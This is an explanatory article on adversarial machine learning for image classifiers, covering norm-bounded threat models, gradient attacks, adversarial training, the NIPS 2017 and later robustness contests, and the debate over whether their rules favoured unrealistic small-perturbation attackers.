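# Did adversarial machine learning competitions steer research toward unrealistic norm-bounded threat models?

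## What is a norm-bounded attack?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make a trained model fail, and of how to build models that resist such attacks. Much of the field works on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". From 2017 on, contests and leaderboards ranked attacks and defences for these programs, and most of them allowed the attacker only to make a small, mathematically bounded change to an image that someone else had chosen. Researchers disagree over whether that rule pulled the field toward a problem that no real attacker poses.

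A neural network classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of h by w pixels has 3hw numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales every value to lie between 0 (fully off) and 1 (fully on), as does most later work. The classifier turns the list into one probability per class and outputs the class with the highest probability. Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes.

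*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) uses the term "adversarial example" broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Many papers use it more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of an image that the model had classified correctly. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of images in a thousand classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no person can see.

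### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another or tamper with the network's weights.

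The attacker may want the model to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

The attacker's knowledge of the model varies more. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, these internals are hidden. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a 2017 contest, distinguishes black-box attackers who can send the model inputs and see its outputs from those who cannot. An attacker without this access can still try a transfer attack, which means building an adversarial example on their own model and hoping it also fools the hidden one. According to the report, between a few percent and almost all such examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data.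 Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

The norm-bounded threat model mostly specifies what the attacker is free to do. The attacker must start from a given image, in practice one from the test set. The attacker then edits the pixel values directly, with no camera or printed sign in between, and may make any change whose size stays within a fixed limit.

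### Measuring the size of a change

Write x for the original list of numbers and δ for the list of changes, so that the model receives x + δ. The size of δ is its Lp norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The choice of p determines how the change is measured. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, treating each image as a point in n-dimensional space. As p grows without limit, the formula comes to depend only on the largest entry, so L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many other values change. L0 counts the entries that changed (it is not strictly a norm, but it is usually called one). Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels for L0, so a pixel counts once whether one or all three of its colour values change.

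If an image has three grey pixels and the change to it is δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), L0 is 2 because two entries changed. L2 is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and L-infinity is 0.04.

The limit on the size is epsilon, written ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers give ε as a fraction such as 8/255. This lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used leaderboard, adopted the limits that were already customary. For CIFAR-10 these are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and for ImageNet 4/255 in L-infinity. An L2 limit applies to the combined change across all values. On a CIFAR-10 picture, 0.5 allows a change of half the range to one value, or about 0.9% of the range to every value.

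The limit has to be small because scoring relies on the altered picture still showing what the original showed, so that the original label stays correct and nobody has to check. This fails when ε is large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry et al., 2017) points out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

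### How the attacker searches

Inside the limit there are far too many possible edits to try one by one. The attacker therefore needs a measure of how close the model is to a mistake, and the loss supplies it. The loss L(x, y) is a number that is low when the model gives the correct label y a high probability and high when it does not. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, it is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label: about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, about 4.6 when it is 1%. The attacker's problem is then

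maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Training a network normally means computing how the loss responds to each weight, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a small increase in each pixel value. These slopes form the gradient. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient once, moving every value by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. This would be the best possible edit in L-infinity if the loss were linear in the pixel values, but the loss curves, so a single long step often misses the best edit.

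The projected gradient attack (PGD, for "projected gradient descent", although the attacker is climbing) takes many short steps and looks at the slopes afresh before each one. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the permitted set and repeat

x ← Π( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, the operation that brings a point outside the permitted set back to the nearest point in it. In L-infinity this is simple clipping. Suppose a colour value was originally 100 on the 0–255 scale and ε is 8, so that it must stay between 92 and 108. The random start puts it at 97. With steps of 2 and a slope that stays positive it climbs through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107 to 109, and the projection sets it back to 108. All the other values go through the same procedure at the same time. Under an L2 limit the projection instead shrinks the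 whole change until its length is ε again.

The method is approximate because following the slope of the loss can lead to a peak that isn't the highest. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The attack ended at many different points, but the final losses were all close to one another. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that there could be isolated, much higher peaks that such attacks miss.

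### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter them within set rules. An input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is called clean or standard accuracy.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report accuracy under a particular attack, which is an upper bound because a better attack might find more errors. The best-known defended model of Mądry and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the attack. It classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With the limit fixed at ε = 8/255, the same model's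 accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven projected steps, and 45.8% under twenty.

The same experiments show that the attack is weaker when the attacker knows less about the network. When Mądry and colleagues built the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy and transferred it, the network's accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when they attacked it directly. When they used a copy trained only on clean images, accuracy was 86.0%, slightly below the network's accuracy on clean images.

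Scores have risen considerably since. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 on the RobustBench leaderboard had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second-place entry had scored 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that the leaderboard uses as its standard test, but a further attack lowered that to 73.10%. So even near the top of a mature leaderboard, reported robust accuracy is an upper bound that another attack may lower. The average entry scores much lower than the leaders. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the 98 defended models listed for this setting and got 87.49% standard accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy.

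Most of these models owe their robustness to adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over the data of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, with the weights now written out. The outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, one takes a batch of training images, runs the projected gradient attack on each against the current network, updates the weights so that the network does better on the attacked versions, and repeats with the next batch. The attack has to run again for every batch because each update changes the network. With seven attack steps per image, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, this takes roughly eight times as many gradient computations as normal training.

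A weak attack in the inner layer is not enough to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on the one-step attack at the larger limits, the networks learned the peculiarities of that attack and had no robustness against the stronger, projected attack. Small networks trained on the projected attack also failed, predicting the same class for every image.

Even where adversarial training works, it lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide network scored 95.2% when trained on clean images alone and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 percentage points. Bunzel found the same average loss across the 41 CIFAR-10 models for which he had the accuracy of a normally trained model with exactly the same architecture.

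The procedure trains the model with the same norm and ε that the test uses, so the defender is optimising almost directly for the score.

### A one-pixel shift

Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three norms, wrote that none of them matches human perception perfectly. Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of sliding a picture sideways by one pixel. People barely notice the shift, but for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm.

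A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, an attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, so the largest allowed change has an L2 size of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, with a straight vertical edge between them, moving the edge one pixel to the left turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white. This changes 96 values by the full range of 1.

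| | Every value moves by 8/255 | The edge moves by one pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values changed | 3,072 | 96 |
| L2 size | about 1.74 | about 9.8 |
| L-infinity size | 8/255, about 0.031 | 1 |

The shift changes pixels at the edge by about 32 times the L-infinity limit. Its L2 size is more than five times that of the largest change the L-infinity limit permits, and almost twenty times the customary L2 limit of 0.5. The shift therefore breaks both limits, though the picture still plainly shows a black half and a white half. It looks small only when measured by the number of values changed, about 3% of the total, and that is because the image is so plain. In a photograph, nearly every pixel differs a little from its neighbour, so a sideways shift changes nearly all of them.

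### The two positions

Gilmer and colleagues argue that papers on defences have mostly studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. In the scenarios they found plausible, the attacker can usually choose the starting input or make visible changes.

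Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is "highly limited" and does not perfectly match real-world threats. They defend it because it is well defined, which lets researchers do principled work toward strong defences. They also argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, so the bounded problem is useful to work on even though solving it would not be enough.

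## What did the contests and leaderboards reward?

In May 2017 Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, announced a contest in attacking and defending image classifiers. It was attached to that year's NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences. Researchers who proposed a defence normally also chose the attacks to test it with, and Kurakin and colleagues explain in their report on the contest that such tests prove little. A defence may survive only because nobody has tried the right attack, and a new attack may look strong only because its inventor implemented the opposing defence badly. A proof of robustness would settle the matter, but deep networks are hard to analyse mathematically. The organisers saw a contest as a middle ground between such tests and a proof, because independent teams would attack each defence and would have a reason to try hard.

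In the same month, Carlini and Wagner broke ten proposed defences with white-box attacks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They warned against reading security scores like other machine learning scores. Higher benchmark accuracy is normally useful in itself, but it is not enough for a defence, because an attacker who learns how the defence works will change the attack.

### How the NIPS 2017 contest worked

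The contest had three tracks. In the untargeted attack track, teams submitted a program that alters an image to fool an unknown classifier. The targeted attack track was similar, but the organisers supplied the class that the classifier should be fooled into choosing. In the defence track, teams submitted a classifier. Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, collected the programs, and the organisers ran them on their own machines. Three optional practice rounds came before the final deadline of 1 October 2017.

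The organisers gathered photographs that fitted the ImageNet classes but appeared in no public dataset, so entrants could reuse existing classifiers that had not been tuned to the test images. The organisers gave entrants 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe the test images as deliberately chosen to be easy. Their network, one of the contest's baseline defences, classified 97.9% of the unaltered images correctly.

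The final had four steps:

1. The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and drew a limit ε for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.
2. They ran every attack on every batch and gave it the value of ε. An attack had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image.
3. They clipped every returned image to the L-infinity limit.
4. They ran every defence on every clipped image and counted the correct labels.

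Because of the clipping, no other kind of attack could score. For example, if a team had shifted a black-and-white edge by one pixel, the pixels that changed from black to white would have been clipped to 16/255 or less, which is nearly black.

The attack programs also couldn't inspect the defences or send them trial images, so every attack was a transfer attack.

An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence earned a point for each image that it labelled correctly. For a defence d the final score was

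score(d) = 1/(|A| · N) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

Here A is the set of attacks, N is the number of images, Iₖ is an image and yₖ is its correct label. The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The score is the average accuracy over all attacks. The formula for an untargeted attack is the same, but with the roles of attack and defense exchanged and "=" replaced by "≠". A targeted attack scored only when the classifier output the chosen class.

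### What averaging did

The final drew 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Programs that failed on some of the images did not count towards their opponents' scores. The published point totals imply that each defence's score was an average over 145 attacks, so a single attack that reduced a defence's accuracy from 100% to zero lowered that defence's score by only about 0.7 percentage points.

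After the contest, the organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most, but they did not use this figure for the ranking.

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | TSAIL (guided denoiser) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim (input randomisation) | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
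| 4 | erko (median filter) | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The entry ranked 24th had the best worst-case figure of all 107 defences and would have won if entries had been ranked that way. An attacker who can choose the attack will choose the one that works, so the worst-case figures in the right-hand column are much closer to what matters for security. Among the untargeted attacks, too, the winner had a weaker worst case than the runner-up. The winner fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average and the runner-up 77.7%, but against each attack's most resistant defence, the success rates were 13.6% for the winner and 34.1% for the runner-up.

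The mix of attacks probably raised the defences' averages too. Since only 91 attacks were untargeted, at least 54 of the 145 must have been targeted, and targeted attacks transferred poorly. The best one reached its chosen class 40.2% of the time, and every one failed completely against at least one defence.

Even the worst-case column can overstate a defence's robustness, because it assumes the attacker uses one program for all images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends taking the best attack for each image separately. If one attack fools a defence on half the images and another fools it on the other half, the defence scores 50% both on average and against its worst attack, but an attacker with both programs can fool it on every image.

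The baseline's history shows how much a score depended on who was attacking. Tramèr and colleagues had trained a large ImageNet network partly on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks. This variant of adversarial training was meant to protect against transfer attacks. In the first practice round, the network came first of 70 entries with 95.3%, ahead of the runner-up's 89.9%. They then published it, so attackers could compute gradients on it directly. Two months later, in the final, it scored 77.3% and came 56th.

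Most of the final defences nevertheless built on this network. Moraes, who placed 24th, added only a random perturbation to each image before passing it on, and his worst case was 53.6%, compared with 1.9% for the baseline. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who placed fourth, put a small median filter in front of several adversarially trained networks. The filter smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median value of its neighbourhood. In one of his tests at ε = 16/255, an attack computed on four such networks without the filter fooled the same four, working as a group, on 100% of images. When the filter was added, it fooled them on about 39%. Attackers in the contest were in the same position, because they didn't know what a defender would place in front of a familiar network.

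Attackers, for their part, did well by guessing which public networks the defenders would use. The same team, TSAIL from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks as well as the defence track. Its untargeted attack added momentum to the usual series of small steps:

g ← μ · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, then x ← x + α · sign(g)

At each step the attack adds the new gradient ∇L, scaled to a standard length, to a running total g and moves in the direction of the total (μ sets how much of the old total remains). This smooths out changes of direction that suit only one network, so the result transfers better to others. The team applied the attack to eight networks at once for ten steps. It found that targeted attacks did not transfer, so for those it attacked several commonly used networks directly, which was enough for first place.

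Kurakin and colleagues concluded that practical systems might achieve reasonable robustness to black-box attacks, although they acknowledged that the worst-case results were much lower. The baseline's score is a reason to doubt their conclusion, because it had also been 95% until attackers could study the network.

### What happened to the winning defences

The winning entry cleaned each image with a separate network, a denoiser, before classifying it. Denoisers normally learn to restore the original pixels. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that this leaves small traces of the attack, which grow from layer to layer in the classifier until they change its answer. They therefore trained the denoiser to minimise

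‖ f(x̂) − f(x) ‖₁

where x is the original image, x̂ the cleaned one and f the output of one of the classifier's last layers. The contest entry averaged the outputs of four networks, each with its own denoiser.

In the paper's own experiments on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, one version of the denoiser kept accuracy at 75.2% under "white-box" attacks at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, compared with 76.2% on clean images. But according to a footnote, these attacks were really "oblivious", meaning the attacker had computed the changes using the classifier alone, without accounting for the denoiser.

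In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran the ordinary projected gradient attack through Liao and colleagues' denoiser and the classifier together. They needed no new technique, because the denoiser is a neural network with usable gradients. Accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 4/255, the smallest limit in the contest, and they could also make the model output a class of their choice for every image. They used the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released for their paper, so the result applies to the method and not necessarily to the four-network contest entry.

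Liao and colleagues had argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practice and that resistance to black-box attacks is more desirable. Athalye and Carlini replied that even a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. Carlini and Wagner had introduced the oblivious attacker, an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences fail even against it.

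The second-placed defence, by Xie and colleagues, resized each image to a random width between 310 and 330 pixels, placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, and passed it to the network that Tramèr and colleagues had published. This gives 3,794 combinations of size and position. The entry averaged the network's outputs over 30 random draws. Xie and colleagues hoped that an adversarial change computed for one combination would fail for another. In a separate paper they tested the method on Inception v3 with an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

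Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker does not need to cover every arrangement. At each step they sampled several arrangements at random, computed the gradient for each and followed the average, a technique called expectation over transformation. With ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), this reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model erred in all ten random trials. They too attacked Inception v3 rather than the contest entry's network. That network would probably not have done much better, since Tramèr and colleagues report that their training method does not protect against multi-step white-box attacks.

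The result also casts doubt on Moraes's 53.6%, because his defence relied on a random step too and nobody in the contest could adapt an attack to it.

### How other contests changed the rules

Mądry's group ran two challenges from 2017 on, one with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and one with CIFAR-10. The group supplied one adversarially trained network for each, and entrants submitted only attacks. The L-infinity limit was 0.3 of the pixel range for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the leaderboards ranked attacks by how far they lowered the network's accuracy. The group first kept the weights secret and later released them, which made white-box attacks possible. Each defence faced many attackers and could not gain from averaging over weak ones, but the test was very narrow. Croce and colleagues note that researchers have tested new attacks on a few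 well-known models so often that some attacks may suit those models in particular.

CAAD 2018, a successor to the NIPS contest, kept nearly all of that contest's rules. But it fixed ε at 32/255, twice the earlier maximum, and allowed about one second per image instead of five, on faster hardware. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe in *CAAD 2018* how they won both attack tracks and came third in defence.

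For the untargeted track, they reused the idea behind a 2017 entry, which trained a neural network to turn any image into an adversarial example. The training happened before the contest, so the time limit hardly mattered. They took a network trained for changes of up to 16/255 and doubled its changes. On the 1,000 development images, this attack fooled the 2017 winner's denoiser every time and the input randomisation defence 99.9% of the time. These results aren't fairly comparable with those from 2017, because the limit was larger and both defences used some of the networks the attack had been trained to fool. Still, the attack beat both defences without being designed to get past the denoiser or the random resizing.

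The defence by Sharma and colleagues shows how far entrants could tune a program to particular opponents. It kept only the two most significant bits of each colour value, to erase any change of up to 32 steps. This fails for most values, because two bits divide the range into four bands of 64 steps, and a change of 32 can push any value from 32 to 223 into a neighbouring band. The defence had 2.0% accuracy against the team's own attack, and adding random noise raised this to 23.8%. The attack added patterns that made classifiers answer "jigsaw puzzle" whatever the picture showed, so the team programmed the defence to give its second choice whenever the first was "jigsaw puzzle". This raised accuracy to 42.0%, which the team acknowledges was possible only because they knew the attack exactly.

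The time limit distorted the results of the targeted track. Sharma and colleagues optimised a targeted attack over random resizing and tested it on a network outside the attacked group. The rules left time for at most ten steps. With ten steps, the attack reached the chosen class on 0.86% of images, compared with 71.5% with 1,000 steps. Smoothing the gradients raised the ten-step rate to 45.9%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner consider such time limits meaningless, arguing that a defence is no more robust because it takes ten times as long to break.

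The Adversarial Vision Challenge at NIPS 2018 departed further from the 2017 design. In its proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) wrote that resisting attacks that cannot query the model is much simpler than resisting attacks aimed at it. They let attacks query the model up to 1,000 times per image and see only the label it chose, not probabilities or gradients. They also dropped the fixed ε, so attackers had to find the smallest change, in L2 distance, that produced an error. For each image, the organisers took the smallest distance found by the five leading attacks. A model's score was the median of these distances over all images, and a higher score was better.

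This stopped weak attacks from diluting the score, since only the best attack on each image counted. But because the score was a median, a model could fail under invisible changes on 249 of the 500 test images without affecting its score, as long as it held up on the rest. The rules also required a model to give the same answer to the same input every time, which ruled out defences that draw new random numbers for each input.

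The RobustBench leaderboard has no deadline and ranks only defences. It returned to a fixed ε and gives the attacker full knowledge of the model. Its four standard attacks run in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly, so an image counts as correct only if all four fail. If a further attack, perhaps one designed for that defence, finds more errors, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy too.

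To make a standard test reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation procedure on each input before answering. They thought such features usually make gradient attacks harder to carry out without making the model much more robust, and that testing them properly requires a hand-designed attack. They acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and said they would lift them once reliable tests existed. The rules would have excluded the input randomisation from 2017 but allowed the guided denoiser, which is deterministic and has usable gradients. However, the projected gradient attack that broke the denoiser is closely related to two of the four standard attacks.

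| | Limit on the change | Attacker's access | Defences admitted | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIPS 2017 | L-infinity, 4/255 to 16/255 | None | Any within the time limit | Average over all attacks |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges | L-infinity, 0.3 and 8/255 | Weights secret at first, then public | The organisers' own network | Accuracy left after the attack |
| CAAD 2018 | L-infinity, 32/255 | None | As in 2017 | As in 2017, by Sharma and colleagues' account |
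| Adversarial Vision Challenge 2018 | No fixed limit, smallest L2 change wins | 1,000 queries per image, label only | Same answer to the same input | Median of the smallest successful changes |
| RobustBench (CIFAR-10) | L-infinity 8/255 or L2 0.5 | Full | No zero gradients, randomness or optimisation loops | Share of images that survive every attack |

### An unrealistic attacker or a weak test?

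All of these contests gave the attacker an image and rewarded only small changes to its pixel values. Even the Adversarial Vision Challenge, which set no fixed limit, ranked attacks by how little they changed the image. If real attackers can do other things, the contests assumed the wrong kind of attacker, and better scoring would not fix that.

The collapse of the 2017 winners is evidence of a problem with the contest's scoring. Athalye and Carlini reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 0% while keeping to the lowest value of the contest's size limit. They had white-box access, which the contest had withheld, so one could answer that no one had claimed the defence would survive it. That answer doesn't apply to the 11.8%, which came from a competitor's program that had no access to the defence and obeyed every rule. The defence failed at the contest's own task against this attack but still won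 first prize, because the scoring gave the attack a weight of one in 145.

Rules about the attacker's knowledge affect both how realistic a contest is and how well it measures robustness, and a rule that improves one can worsen the other. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send it queries. The 2017 contest allowed none of this. Brendel and colleagues had earlier run a benchmark that gave attackers the model's gradients, and they judged it useful for measuring robustness but unrealistic as a security scenario. Full access is a reasonable way to find a model's errors even if no real attacker would have it.

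RobustBench corrected most of the measurement problems of 2017. Weak attacks no longer dilute the score, defenders can't benefit from an attacker not knowing how their model works, and anyone can lower a published figure by finding a better attack. Croce and colleagues still kept the usual limits on perturbation size, and they describe robustness within those limits as necessary but not sufficient. They added separate leaderboards for common image corruptions, which measure average accuracy without an attacker. On the norm-bounded leaderboards, a model gets no credit for also withstanding a sideways shift of the image.

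## Did contests create the focus on small perturbations?

The contests adopted an existing focus on small perturbations. When Google Brain announced the NIPS 2017 contest, researchers had been studying barely visible changes to images for more than three years, and the contest's organisers had already published experiments with nearly the same limits on perturbation size. But a contest can strengthen a habit it did not start, for example by supplying code, models and rankings for only one setting. The evidence that this happened is weaker for the 2017 contest than for the later RobustBench leaderboard.

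### Where the limit came from

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network that had learned from different pictures. They set no limit on the change. Instead they searched for the smallest one that worked:

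minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to the model giving x + δ a chosen wrong label and every value of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

The result was interesting because the perturbations were small. A network that recognised objects as people do should not change its classification because of something people can hardly see.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a fixed limit in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They noted that an image file with 256 levels per colour value discards differences smaller than about 1/255 of the range, so there is no good reason for a classifier's answer to change when every value moves by less than that. They therefore expected the same label for any change with an L-infinity size below ε, where ε is small enough for the camera or file format to discard.

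They then explained how such tiny changes could matter. A linear model multiplies each of the n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by

ε · m · n,

where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The limit on each value stays the same as pictures get larger, but the total effect grows with n. With ε = 1/255 and m = 0.01, the output rises by about 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values. For a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, it rises by about 10.5. Goodfellow and his co-authors suspected that deep networks behave much like linear models in this respect. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same step to a deep network, with the gradient in place of the weights.

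The argument from file precision only justifies a limit of about 1/255, yet in the same paper Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, or about 64 of 255 steps. They justified this larger limit by noting that MNIST digits are almost purely black and white and that people can still read them after such a change. The contest's limits of 4/255 to 16/255 also need a justification based on what people can still recognize, since any camera would record changes of that size.

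In 2016 Carlini and Wagner went back to searching for the smallest change, but replaced the requirement that the attack succeed with a penalty. In the notation of the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, slightly simplified, their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ(x + δ) − fₜ(x + δ), −κ ),

where fᵢ is the model's score for class i and t is the class the attacker wants. The second term is positive as long as some other class outscores t. It falls as t takes the lead and stops falling once the lead reaches κ, after which the attack can only gain by shrinking the change. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. This attack needs no ε, but it still treats a smaller norm as a better attack.

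The contest's numbers come from two 2016 papers by Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, who also come first in the contest report's author list. In July, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, they limited most of their experiments to changes of at most 16 steps, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if at all, and that attacks already succeed often within that range. In November, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, they applied adversarial training to ImageNet and tested it at 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. They found that a network trained at a single ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a random limit of up to 16 for each training image.

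| Feature of the 2017 contest | Earlier use |
| --- | --- |
| Attack on a network the attacker cannot see | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 |
| Fixed limit in L-infinity | Goodfellow and colleagues, December 2014 |
| Largest limit of 16/255 | *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, July 2016 |
| Several limits, drawn at random | Kurakin and colleagues, November 2016, for training |

The November paper also suggests why the same three researchers would want a contest. Their adversarially trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly under a one-step attack at 16/255, but only 1.5% under an attack that took many small steps within the same limit. The organisers later said they held the contest because of this kind of uncertainty about whether a defence that withstands one attack would also withstand a slightly better one. The contest was therefore a response to a measurement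 problem in a setting they were already using.

Mądry and colleagues published their paper in June 2017, a month after the announcement and a month before the contest opened. Their mathematics covered any set of permitted changes to the input, but they chose the L-infinity limit for their experiments because others had recently studied it as a natural option. They called broader notions of similarity "an important direction for future research". In the same paper they invited other researchers to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so two separate groups set up public tests of the same kind of robustness at almost the same time. Neither group probably got the norm bound from the other's contest, since both could take it from the papers of 2013 to 2016.

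### A toy problem

Goodfellow helped organise the 2017 contest and co-wrote the 2018 critique of the small-perturbation setting. According to that critique, by Gilmer and colleagues, the 2013 work had no security motivation, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-bounded examples as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

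The toy problem of small perturbations was easy to evaluate because a slightly altered picture keeps its original label, so nobody has to check it. Most possible inputs are far from any labelled picture, and there is no comparably simple way to label them automatically.

This account comes from a critique of how the field had used the idea, published more than three years after the paper it describes, so hindsight may have coloured it. The 2014 paper supports part of it. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as learning from a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". One of the main benefits they reported was better accuracy on clean MNIST images, where adversarial training lowered one network's error from 0.94% to 0.84% and a larger network reached 0.78%. These results are useful for understanding or improving networks even if there is no attacker.

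However, the security framing predated the contest, and Goodfellow had a part in it. In the November 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues described adversarial examples as potential security threats to practical applications and recommended adversarial training where security is a concern. In the contest report, the organisers and their co-authors described the contest as "a much better simulation of a real-life security scenario" than a test conducted by a defence's inventor. That is probably true, but both kinds of test stay inside the norm bound, so the comparison doesn't show that the norm bound resembles real attacks.

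In a footnote to the 2018 critique, Goodfellow still defended research on small-norm changes as basic research on deep networks, and said it might later have implications for security.

### What the contests could have added

Later papers that copy a contest's procedure would be one sign of influence. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is an example. All five members of the team that came second in the 2017 defence track by resizing images at random worked on the paper, which used the same random resizing for attack. At each step, the program sometimes resized the image before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation would not depend too closely on the details of one network.

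To test the attack "in practice", they rebuilt the contest and did not attack any deployed system. They split 5,000 images into 50 batches, drew one of the contest's four perturbation limits for each batch, and attacked the three highest-ranked defences and three of the official baselines. Combined with the momentum method from the winning entry, their attack fooled these six models 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack alone. Against their own 2017 defence, it raised the success rate from 45.7% to 69.8%.

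But the contest was only an additional test in this paper. For the main experiments, Xie and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet pictures and a perturbation limit of 15 steps, and took their other default settings from *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They could have run most of the paper's experiments unchanged without the contest.

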